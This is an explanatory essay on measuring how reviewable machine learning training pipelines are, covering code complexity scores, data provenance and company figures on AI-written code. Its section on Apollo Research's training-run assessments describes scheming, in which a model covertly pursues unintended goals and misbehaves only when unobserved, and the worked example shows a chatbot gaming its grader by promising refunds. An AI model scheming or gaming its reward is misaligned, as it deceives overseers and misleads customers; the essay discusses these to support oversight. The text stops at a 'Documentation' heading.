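# Measuring how reviewable a machine learning training pipeline is

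## What there is to review in a training pipeline

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts over many small steps until the model's outputs fit some goal. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them. The training pipeline is easier to inspect. It consists of everything that determines the trained model: the code, settings, data, grading rules, and underlying software and hardware. People review a pipeline to confirm that it does what its builders intended, to find faults, and to predict what kind of model it will produce.

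Some training pipelines are clearly easier to review than others, but there is no accepted unit for measuring the difference. A program can compute scores from source code with almost no effort, while experiments in which reviewers look for planted faults or predict the result of a training run take a lot of work. The practical question is whether any of these scores correlates with how well reviewers do in the experiments, especially at predicting what training will produce.

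### The parts of a small pipeline

Suppose a software company wants a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. It takes an existing language model with one billion weights and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small, chosen dataset.

At the centre is the training loop, perhaps 200 lines of code. The loop draws 16 examples from the dataset, each a customer's question $x$ with a good answer $y$, and computes how much probability the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to each successive word or word fragment $y_t$ of the answer. From these probabilities it computes a loss, which for one example is

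$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is small when the model gives the good answer a high probability. The loop averages the loss over the 16 examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, and draws the next 16. Three passes through 6,000 examples take 1,125 steps.

The configuration is a separate file that sets the learning rate $\eta$ (how far the weights move at each step), the batch size of 16, the three passes over the data, and the random seed that fixes the shuffling order. If someone types 0.0002 for the learning rate instead of the planned 0.00002, the same code produces a different model.

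The next part to review is the data recipe, which covers what data the company uses and how it makes, filters, mixes and orders them. In this pipeline, 4,000 of the question-and-answer pairs come from old support tickets, and a larger language model wrote the other 2,000. A filter drops every answer shorter than 20 words. A reviewer can read the whole recipe, which fits on a page, but only a sample of the data, which run to about a million words.

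After this stage the company adds a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader, or reward function, gives each one a score $r(x, y)$. The loop now adjusts the weights to raise the average score. The company's grader is another language model with a one-paragraph instruction to score each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness.

All of this runs on specific versions of software libraries and on specific chips. Both affect how the machine rounds numbers and the order in which it adds them, and the resulting small differences can grow over 1,125 steps.

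The last part is the log of decisions made during the run, which is easy to forget because the computer doesn't need it. Suppose the scores jump on the second day. An engineer reads some answers and finds that the model has begun to promise refunds. The engineer goes back to a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) from six hours earlier, adds a sentence to the grader's instruction and restarts. The final files contain the new sentence, but only the log, if anyone kept one, shows why it was added and that an earlier attempt went wrong.

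### Reviewability depends on the question

A reviewer of this pipeline might have to check whether the code matches its description. If the documentation mentions a filter at 20 words, the reviewer can find that line in the code and compare the number. It is harder to tell whether the pipeline contains faults, because code can match a mistaken description and some faults change the model without stopping the run or raising an error. The reviewer might also ask what the trained model will do, but that answer does not exist until someone runs the pipeline. The question may also concern behaviour far from anything in the training data, such as how a billing chatbot responds to a medical question.

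Reviewability is how well a reviewer $r$, with a budget $b$ of time and tools, can answer a set of questions $Q$ about a pipeline from its materials $M$. We can write it as a function $R(M, r, b, Q)$. A claim that a pipeline "is reviewable" is incomplete unless it specifies all four. Reviewability can therefore rise without any edit to the pipeline, for instance if the reviewer gets a second day or a better search tool. Legibility, meaning how easily a person can read and follow the text of the code or data, is narrower. It probably helps reviewability, but how much depends on the question.

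The billing chatbot's pipeline can look far more reviewable on some questions than on others. Suppose an experienced engineer has all the files and two hours, but isn't allowed to run anything. She answers 20 yes-or-no questions about whether the code matches its documentation and gets 19 right. She then answers 20 yes-or-no questions about how the trained model will behave, such as whether its answers will be longer than the original model's, whether it will admit that it does not know a refund rule, and whether it will agree with a customer who states the policy wrongly. She gets 12 of these right. Random guessing would get 10 of each set right on average, so on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, (correct − 10)/(20 − 10), she scores 0.9 on the documentation questions and 0.2 on the forecasts.

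She understood all the code, including the grader, which is a dozen lines that send an answer to another model and read back a number. But what the chatbot learns depends on which answers that other model scores highly, perhaps long, confident or flattering ones, and the dozen lines contain no information about that. She could have got one of the forecasts right if she had spent some of her two hours reading the data, because the filter on short answers had removed nearly every "I don't know, let me ask a colleague" from the support tickets. Tidier code would not have improved her forecasts much.

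### Reliability and predictive validity

A forecasting test like this one is expensive because someone has to train the model to find out whose forecast was right. This makes it appealing to use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Two candidates are the length of the code and a reviewer's own rating of how well she understood it.

Any such measure needs to be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. The measurement can be repeated with the same reviewer a month later, a second reviewer of similar skill, or new questions about the same pipeline. The score of 12 out of 20 above has weak reliability. Guessing on 20 such questions has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a reviewer with no foresight would often score 12.

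The measure also needs predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts the outcome it is meant to stand for. Researchers can estimate this by applying the measure to several pipelines, recording the outcome for each (say, the accuracy of reviewers' forecasts once the models exist), and computing the correlation between the two, which can't be done with a single pipeline.

A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example from measuring productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anyone who recounts the lines will get the same total, so the measure is almost perfectly reliable. But Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130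 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower still.

Low reliability does put a ceiling on predictive validity. In classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of measurement error, the correlation between a measure $X$ and an outcome $Y$ cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, provided that their errors are independent:

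$$|r_{XY}| \le \sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}$$

If agreement between reviewers' scores is 0.5 and agreement between the outcomes of repeated runs is 0.8, the highest correlation one can expect to observe between score and outcome is about 0.63. The repeatability of the outcome matters because two runs of the same pipeline can produce somewhat different models. A weak correlation between a code score and a training outcome may therefore mean that the score is useless, the reviewers were noisy, or the training was noisy.

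### How much of the work AI systems now do

When engineers write a pipeline by hand, at least one person has usually understood each line. It is becoming less safe to assume this at the companies that train the largest models. Nearly all the evidence for this change comes from the companies' own counts, and they sell the tools that write the code.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company put Claude's share at more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The two figures are not directly comparable. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026)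 notes that the prospectus does not define "contribution" and that Anthropic concedes in it that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

The filing also covers parts of the pipeline other than code. Business Standard lists running experiments, generating and processing training data, and automating evaluations and safety audits among the jobs that Claude increasingly does. Anthropic also rates its research as a whole on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, created by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous, and it built the measure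 from internal records such as Slack messages.

OpenAI's figures are more uneven. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. This figure matters more for reviewers because those environments include the models' tasks and often the graders, so agents are attempting a sensitive part of the pipeline and failing most of the time. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the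 models improved, so the rise since March may not reflect only a gain in ability.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the published report, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

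More code means more to review. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck and now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The essay does not report the number of false alarms.

The same essay defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. For the first criterion, Anthropic reports success rates, including 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, with Claude judging success. The second criterion is closer to reviewability, but Anthropic presents no measurement of it. It reports only that many of its staff believe Claude's code is now roughly on par with human code, though there is no full consensus.

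### Apollo Research's training-run assessments

The most explicit recent proposal for outside review of pipelines is *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, a July 2026 post by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. A training-run assessment is an in-depth analysis of post-training, the stages between a model's initial training on general text and its release. Apollo is concerned about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argues that tests of the finished model will miss scheming only if the model chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. Even then, earlier checkpoints might show signs of scheming. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely, and argues that the assessments would be justified even if it were only plausible.

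It distinguishes three kinds of assessment by what the assessor gets to see.

In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests intermediate versions of the model but does not see the training data or algorithms. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the outputs, or give the assessor access to the checkpoints to follow up on anything that looks odd. Either way, the assessor needs the model's raw written reasoning. Large amounts of this reasoning would help competitors copy the model, so Apollo suggests keeping the analysis on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them.

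Data inspections examine first the fine-tuning datasets, then the reinforcement-learning environments and reward models, and then the records of the model's attempts during training. To interpret those records, an assessor must also know the training objective, settings such as batch size, and how the developer treats bad attempts. These secrets fit into a few sentences, and network controls can't stop an assessor from remembering them, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Apollo therefore proposes starting small, for example with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or with an old run whose secrets have lost value.

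A process review covers the decision log, in which the developer records what it noticed at each turning point and what it did in response. The developer shares this log, perhaps with redactions. Apollo expects this to be much easier to arrange than data inspection. It wants the log because repeated repair is itself a form of optimisation. The engineer who rewound the billing chatbot made one sensible correction, but a developer who repeatedly sees alarming reasoning and trains on nicer-looking reasoning may end up with a model that only looks better.

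The proposal covers data, graders and decisions well. It treats training code and configuration mainly as context for reading the data. A checkpoint evaluation tests only the model that the pipeline produces.

Apollo acknowledges that the method does not exist yet. Nobody has observed a schemer emerge in the wild, so "it is not clear how to correctly test for it, even with perfect access". Assessors and developers would have to work together to develop techniques for data inspection. For process reviews, Apollo says nobody knows which kinds of repeated correction are acceptable and which are harmful. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it intends to conduct such assessments itself.

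Outside reviewers may get access to training pipelines before they have a tested method for reviewing them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to its own employees' access. In terms of $R(M, r, b, Q)$, this would enlarge the materials but wouldn't show how accurately the reviewers answer. Apollo's post describes no trial in which assessors examined a run with known problems. Without such a trial, an assessor's clean report comes with no estimate of how often that assessor misses problems.

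## Readability, complexity and modularity scores

The easiest measures to obtain are scores that a program computes from source code. Like a count of merged lines, they are almost perfectly reliable, but their predictive validity is much less certain. Several teams have compared the scores with how well programmers understand code, and the results are mostly disappointing. The differences between training code and other software are a further reason for doubt.

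### How the scores work

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent routes through a piece of code. The program first draws a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of lines that always run together, and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. With $E$ edges, $N$ nodes and $P$ separate graphs (one per function), the score is

$$M = E - N + 2P$$

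A ten-line training loop for the billing chatbot might look like this in Python:

```python
model.train()
for epoch in range(3):
    for batch in loader:
        loss = answer_loss(model, batch)
        if not isfinite(loss):
            continue
        loss.backward()
        optimizer.step()
        optimizer.zero_grad()
        log(loss)
```

The graph has seven nodes: the opening line, the test for another epoch (a pass over the data), the test for another batch, the loss calculation with its check, the skip, the four lines that update the weights and log the loss, and the exit. One edge leads from the opening line to the epoch test. Two edges each leave the epoch test, the batch test and the loss check, and one edge each leads from the skip and the update back to the batch test. That makes nine edges, so $M = 9 - 7 + 2 = 4$. Counting the decision points, here two loops and one `if`,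 and adding one gives the same answer more quickly.

Cognitive complexity is a newer score from SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools. It also counts loops and conditions, but gives each a weight of one plus its nesting depth. The outer loop above counts 1, the inner loop 2 and the `if` 3, for a total of 6. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) gives a similar example, in which three control structures in a row have a cognitive complexity of only 3, while their cyclomatic complexity is 4 whether they are nested or not. By default, SonarSource's checker reports functions that score above 15, so it would not report the loop above.

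Some tools combine several counts. The Maintainability Index, for example, is

$$MI = 171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,M - 16.2 \ln L$$

where $L$ is the number of lines and $V$ is the Halstead volume (the number of operators and operands in the code, times the base-2 logarithm of how many distinct ones there are). An extra branch lowers the index by 0.23. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by about 11, so the index is largely a measure of length.

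In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2010), Buse and Weimer based a readability score on people's opinions. They had 120 people rate 100 short Java snippets from 1 to 5, and computed 25 features of each snippet, such as line length and the number of loops, blank lines and comments. They trained a classifier on this data to predict which snippets people would call readable. It was right about 80% of the time and predicted the ratings better than the average human rater did. The score also correlated with code changes and defect reports across 2.2 million lines of code, which is some evidence that it predicts defects, but not that it predicts how well a reader understands the code. Later models have added features of names and comments, or replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network.

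Modularity scores describe how code divides into parts. Coupling counts how many other modules a module depends on. Cohesion is how closely the functions inside a module belong together. A common measure counts the pairs of functions that share no variables and subtracts the pairs that do, with a minimum of zero, so a high result means low cohesion. Suppose the chatbot's data module has one function that loads support tickets, one that filters them and one that emails a progress report. Loading and filtering share the list of tickets, but the email function shares nothing with either. Two pairs share no variables and one pair does, so the result is 2 − 1 = 1. Moving the email function to another module lowers the result to 0.

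### How well they predict understanding

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) reports the broadest test of such scores. The researchers took 50 Java methods of 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known projects and chose them to differ as much as possible on the metrics. The 63 participants, 13 of them professional developers and the rest students, each read up to eight methods and could look things up online. When a participant claimed to understand a method, the study's website hid it and asked what a name meant, what a call to another part of the project was for, and what an outside library was for. The researchers compared the 444 evaluations with 121 metrics, 105 describing the code and the rest its documentation or the developer.

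None of the metrics came close to being useful. The team measured rank correlation with Kendall's τ. Of the 73 metrics left after it dropped near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation above 0.1 with any measure of understanding. The largest correlation with correct answers was −0.16, for textual coherence, and it had the wrong sign, since readers did slightly worse on more coherent code. Combining metrics helped a little, but the best combined model was still wrong in a third of cases when predicting whether a reader would get at least two of the three answers right.

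One problem with code scores is that they ignore who is reviewing the code, and no single number for a method can fit all its readers. In this experiment, results varied slightly more between readers of the same method (a variance of 0.13) than between methods read by the same person (0.12).

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, got a better result for cognitive complexity. They gathered data from ten earlier experiments covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations, computed the score for every snippet and pooled the correlations. If the score works, it should correlate positively with the time readers take and negatively with correct answers and with readers' ratings of how easy the code is.

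| Outcome | Studies | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Ease, as rated by readers | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity in a scanner | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

They also combined time and correctness into one measure of difficulty, which had a pooled correlation of 0.40 with the score.

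Cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took and, more weakly, with how hard they thought the code was, but hardly at all with whether they were right. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for harder code by spending longer on it. If so, the score would still be useful for planning, since a reviewer with a fixed number of hours gets through less of a complex pipeline, but it would be a poor guide to how far to trust the reviewer's conclusions.

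The gap between 0.54 here and 0.16 in the earlier study is also smaller than it looks. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the readers of each snippet before computing correlations, which removes the differences between readers that weaken Scalabrino and colleagues' correlations. They also converted τ to Pearson's $r$, which usually gives larger numbers. The standard conversion, $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$, turns a τ of 0.16 into an $r$ of about 0.25. The snippets were also mostly simple, and only two of the ten datasets had any that scored above 15, the threshold for SonarSource's warnings.

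A small later experiment cast doubt on cognitive complexity even as a predictor of time. Lavazza and colleagues gave three master's students 32 faulty Java methods to repair, chosen so that finding the fault was the hard part. The students fixed them all, taking 28 minutes on average. Models that predicted the time from cognitive complexity were off by 8.8 minutes on average, about the same as models that used the number of lines (8.7) and slightly worse than those that used cyclomatic complexity (7.6). Using several scores at once didn't help. These errors are large, given that the times had a standard deviation of 11.8 minutes. If the times were roughly bell-shaped, always guessing the average would have been off by about 9 minutes. Students' times for the same method could also differ widely, and one method took one student 77 minutes and another student 30. With three participants the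 study can't settle much, but it gives no reason to prefer cognitive complexity to a line count.

Learned readability scores have also done badly on new code. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, 2023) compared four successors to Buse and Weimer's model with the opinions of 390 programmers on 120 Java programs written by ChatGPT. The best model's correlation with the programmers' opinions was 0.33, where 0 is chance, and the other three were between −0.04 and 0.03. One of them classed 118 of the 120 programs as readable.

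The programmers didn't agree much with each other either, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Unreliable ratings limit how well any score can correlate with them, but each program had about 23 ratings on average, and the usual formula for pooling raters puts the reliability of such an average near 0.8. A good readability score could therefore have correlated with the average ratings much better than these models did. The sample was lopsided, though, with only 16 programs that a clear majority called unreadable.

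The most encouraging results come from the easier task of comparing two snippets of code instead of scoring one. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained models on both tasks, using 150 snippets from the data of Scalabrino and colleagues and of Buse and Weimer. When the models scored one snippet at a time, only about half beat a naive rule such as always giving the most common answer. When they predicted which of two snippets people understood better on average, or whether the two were equal, 96.8% of the set-ups beat the naive rule, often by a wide margin. On pairs from Scalabrino's data, one model based on decision trees reached 0.89 on a combined accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the naive rule got 0.44. Results were more mixed when the models predicted which snippet a particular developer would find easier.

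Comparison suits code review because the reviewer usually has both an old and a new version of the code. The 38 practitioners surveyed by De Silva and colleagues agreed. But the experiment paired unrelated snippets, which may be easier to tell apart than two versions of the same function. The highest scores also deserve some suspicion. Each snippet in Scalabrino's data had only eight or nine readers, so the order of two snippets can depend on one person's answer, which can't be predicted from the code. One model nevertheless reached 0.93 on whether readers got all three questions right. The 50 snippets were split into ten test groups, so each group had only about five snippets, or ten distinct pairs. Repeating the result on new code would make it more convincing.

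The same study tested the language models GPT-5.4 (with reasoning switched off) and Qwen2.5-Coder without training them on the task. They did worse than the naive rule at spotting deceptive code, which readers claim to understand but then answer questions about wrongly. In pairs where the snippet that more readers claimed to understand was also the more deceptive one, the models were wrong 66% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. De Silva and colleagues think the models respond to the same surface clarity that misleads people. If so, a language model's rating of a pipeline's code as clear is not independent evidence that reviewers will understand it.

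Coupling and cohesion have had less testing than the other scores. Scalabrino and colleagues left out measures of whole systems, because they were studying single methods. They do describe an older model of software quality in which cohesion makes a system easier to understand and coupling makes it harder. The model's ratings of 14 versions of one project correlated with the overall quality judgements of 11 out of 13 evaluators. That is a small sample, and a judgement of overall quality isn't a test of understanding. (Later sections take up experiments that test readers more directly.)

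All these experiments used short pieces of general software, mostly in Java. The closest thing to training code in Scalabrino's sample is five methods from Weka, a machine learning toolkit. There are reasons to expect the scores to do worse on a training pipeline.

### Changing anything changes everything

Programmers split code into modules so that they can change one without thinking about the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that this fails for machine learning. A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how the model uses the rest. They call this the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything") and apply it to settings, sampling methods and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

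A model with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a company predicts how likely a customer is to complain, $y$, from the number of late bills, $x_1$, and the number of overcharges, $x_2$. Both inputs have a variance of 1, their correlation is $\rho = 0.8$, and in truth $y = x_1 + x_2$. Trained on both, a linear model gives each a weight of 1. Now an engineer deletes the module that computes overcharges. Late bills partly stand in for the missing input, and their weight becomes

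$$w_1 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_1 + x_2,\, x_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_1)} = 1 + \rho = 1.8$$

The module that computes late bills hasn't changed and never called the deleted module, so a coupling score for the two would be zero. But they are connected through the data, and training carries that connection into the model.

The billing chatbot has the same problem. Its filter on short answers and its grader can sit in separate files with no shared variables. But the filter removes "I don't know" answers, so the model seldom writes one during reinforcement learning and the grader seldom gets one to score. A reviewer who studies only the grader could correctly conclude that it rewards honest uncertainty and still be wrong about how the chatbot behaves.

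Modular code does help a reviewer answer some questions. For example, a reviewer can more easily check that the filter's threshold is 20 words when the filter has its own file. The CACE principle applies only to questions about the trained model. It rests on engineering experience, without figures for how large the knock-on changes usually are, and many may be too small to matter. Sculley and colleagues suggest either training separate models and combining their outputs, which limits the mixing, or monitoring the model's predictions for changes. Monitoring requires training and running the model, so a reviewer can't do it from the code alone.

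### Configuration, glue code and code smells

Code scores also miss much of what determines the model. Sculley and colleagues report that in a mature system the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code, and each can contain a mistake. Changing `range(3)` to `range(300)` in the loop above leaves its complexity scores at 4 and 6. Ten settings with three plausible values each allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different pipelines, all with the same code and scores. The number of settings is a simple measure of configuration size, but the number that differ from the last run known to work may be more useful to a reviewer. Sculley and colleagues recommend making such differences easy to see, detecting unused settings automatically and putting configuration changes through code review.

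Much of the code in a machine learning system is glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose libraries. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may be at least 95% glue code and at most 5% machine learning code. This makes average complexity scores misleading. If the functions in a codebase have an average complexity of 4, and the average for the 5% that do the learning doubles from 4 to 8, the overall average rises only to 4.2.

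Old experiments create a similar problem. Engineers often try an idea by adding a branch that a setting switches on, then leave the branch in place. Ten such switches add only 10 to the cyclomatic complexity, but they allow 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody has run. A reviewer has to work out which switches were on.

One response is to look for code smells specific to machine learning. A code smell is a pattern that often accompanies problems but isn't necessarily a fault. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (Zhang, Cruz and van Deursen, 2022) catalogues 22 of them, collected from research papers, practitioners' writing, code changes on GitHub and questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Some mainly waste time or memory. Others can directly affect what the model learns, such as relying on a library's default settings, leaving randomness uncontrolled, forgetting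 to clear the gradients between steps, or letting test data leak into training.

Deleting `optimizer.zero_grad()` from the training loop above would introduce one of these smells. Each update would then use the sum of all the gradients so far instead of the latest one. The loop would be a line shorter, with the same cyclomatic and cognitive complexity and a slightly better Maintainability Index. Smell counts suit training code better than these general scores because a smell checker could catch mistakes like this that the scores miss. But a checker finds only the patterns on its list, and the catalogue doesn't establish that pipelines with fewer smells are easier to review or more likely to turn out as their builders expect.

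### The ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), also from Google, takes a broader approach. Its score comes from a checklist of 28 tests that a team should be running on its machine learning system, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring in use. The tests cover, for example, whether every input is worth having, whether a simpler model would do as well, whether training is reproducible and whether the team gets a warning when prediction quality falls.

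A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the written results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up its points in each of the four sections, to a maximum of seven per section, and its final score is the lowest total. Suppose the company behind the billing chatbot has 4 points for data, 3 for model development, 5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its final score is 0.5, even though its points add up to 12.5.

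Breck and colleagues use the minimum because they consider all four areas essential. If the score were a sum, the company could offset its poor monitoring with more data tests and still not notice when the chatbot started to go wrong. With the minimum, the company can raise its score only by improving its weakest area. On their scale, a zero suggests a research project more than a working product, and anything above 5 is exceptional.

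Several of the tests would help a reviewer, especially those on reproducible training, on reviewing and storing the model's specification, and on testing the code that prepares the inputs. But the score measures how ready a system is for use. A carefully documented pipeline whose model has never been released could score zero because it has no monitoring. The separate section totals are more useful than the final score for judging reviewability, though they still only record which checks a team performs. A team can run a check every night on a pipeline that an outsider couldn't understand. The checklist comes from experience at Google, and Breck and colleagues don't test whether a higher score goes with fewer failures or better predictions of what a model will do.

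### Two versions of a loss function

The billing chatbot's loss should cover only the words of the good answer. In practice the loop processes several conversations at once, each containing a customer's question and an answer, and pads the shorter ones with filler so that they all have the same length. An engineer could write the averaging step like this:

```python
def average_loss(token_losses):
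    # Average the loss over the batch.
    return token_losses.mean()
```

or like this:

```python
def avg(l, m):
    return (l * m).sum() / m.sum()
```

The first version is easier to read because it has descriptive names, an accurate comment and a single operation. The second has one-letter names and no comment, so the reader has to work out that `m` is a list of ones and zeros marking which positions belong to an answer. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0, so these scores don't distinguish them. A reviewer going by names and comments would prefer the first.

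The first version trains on questions and filler as well as answers, although the company meant to train only on answers. Take two conversations, each padded to 200 positions. One has a question of 60 positions, an answer of 20 and 120 of filler, and the other has a question of 60 and an answer of 140. Only 160 of the 400 positions belong to answers, so 60% of the positions in the average are questions or filler. Some of the questions contain customers' mistaken claims about the refund policy, and training on them makes the model more likely to write those claims itself.

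A reviewer can't spot the problem from the logged loss alone. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 on answers, 3.0 on questions and close to 0 on filler, which is easy to predict. The second version logs a loss of 2.0, while the first logs (160 × 2.0 + 120 × 3.0 + 120 × 0) / 400 = 1.7, which looks like the better run. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know that the batches contain questions and filler, and that information is in the code that prepares the data.

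## Measuring how reviewable the data recipe is

A reviewer can find out what goes into the billing chatbot's batches by reading the examples, because there are only 6,000 and they are short. A large language model trains on billions of documents, far more than anyone can read, so its reviewers have to rely on indirect measures of the data. Most of these are easy to compute, but they measure something narrower than they seem to.

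Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful test case because its code, data, training logs and intermediate checkpoints are all public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

### Origins and processing steps

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, separates provenance (where a piece of data came from) from lineage (how it has changed since). A simple measure of provenance is the share of examples that a reviewer can trace to a source. Suppose the billing company kept the ticket number for 3,600 of its 4,000 support-ticket examples, but didn't save the prompts for the other 2,000 examples in the dataset, which a language model wrote. A reviewer could then trace 3,600 of the 6,000 examples, or 60%. She should measure this by trying to trace a sample of perhaps 100 examples, because even a complete source column can be wrong.

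For lineage, she can count the steps between the source and the training batch. Olmo 3's web data began as 252.6 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, long, repetitive or full of symbols, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. They then cut repeated passages, sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and decided how often to repeat each group. That makes roughly 15 steps, depending on what counts as one.

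The kinds of steps in the recipe matter more. A reviewer can read the rule behind a length limit, but other steps apply a trained model, and she can see only what went into that model. For example, Olmo 3's quality classifier learned to give higher scores to text that resembles a collection of chatbot conversations and explanatory answers. She would have to run the classifier to find out which web pages it scores highly.

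The proportions of the mix also came out of a calculation. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, about five for each category of data, and scored them on a set of tasks. *Olmix* (2026), which sets out the method, fits a formula for each task $i$:

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i^\top p)$$

Here $p$ lists the share of each category, and $c_i$ and $A_i$ are fitted numbers. A solver then looks for the $p$ with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on how often any category may repeat. A reviewer can check or rerun this procedure, but the only justification for the large share of science pages is that tiny models did better that way on the chosen tasks. With tasks that emphasised maths, coding or question answering, the method produced different mixtures. The team also worked out the web proportions on another web dataset, because its own wasn't finished, and expected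 them to carry over.

Datasets are also built from other datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to reconstruct the ancestry of 83 popular post-training datasets. The agents read each dataset's web page, paper, code repository and blog posts, recorded its sources with supporting evidence, and then did the same for each source. People checked the links where the agents' confidence was low. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. Its average depth is 2.92 for maths datasets and 1.05 for general ones.

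Some of the findings would surprise a reviewer who had read only a dataset's description. In one dataset, 46.48% of the material was redundant because the dataset included the same earlier collection through more than one source. Another, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the problems in a maths benchmark it didn't list as a source, so a model trained on it could score well on that benchmark partly from memory.

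Depth is a doubtful measure of reviewability, though. The agents stop when they find no earlier source, so a dataset whose makers never mentioned their sources looks the same as an original one. Li and colleagues used depth to describe how datasets develop and did not test whether reviewers make more mistakes on deeper ones.

### Text that models wrote

Another candidate measure is the share of the data that language models wrote. Olmo 3's midtraining stage, which follows a much longer pretraining stage, uses 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of selected text. Sources that the team labels synthetic make up about 57.5% of those tokens. The share for pretraining is unknown, because the web pages run to the end of 2024 and some of them presumably contain unlabelled chatbot output.

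The label "synthetic" covers very different kinds of maths data. Some of it is real web pages that a model rewrote. For another part, the team started from 7,500 existing problems, generated 100 similar ones for each, then added Python solutions and conversations about them.

Synthetic text can be easier to review than web text, because one page of instructions may be used to generate a billion tokens. The reviewer can read the instructions and a few dozen results. But a flaw in the generating model's writing can recur throughout a set of 750,000 problems, and reading the instructions won't reveal it. The reviewer therefore needs to know which model wrote the text and how the team filtered it, as well as what percentage of the data is synthetic.

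### Documentation

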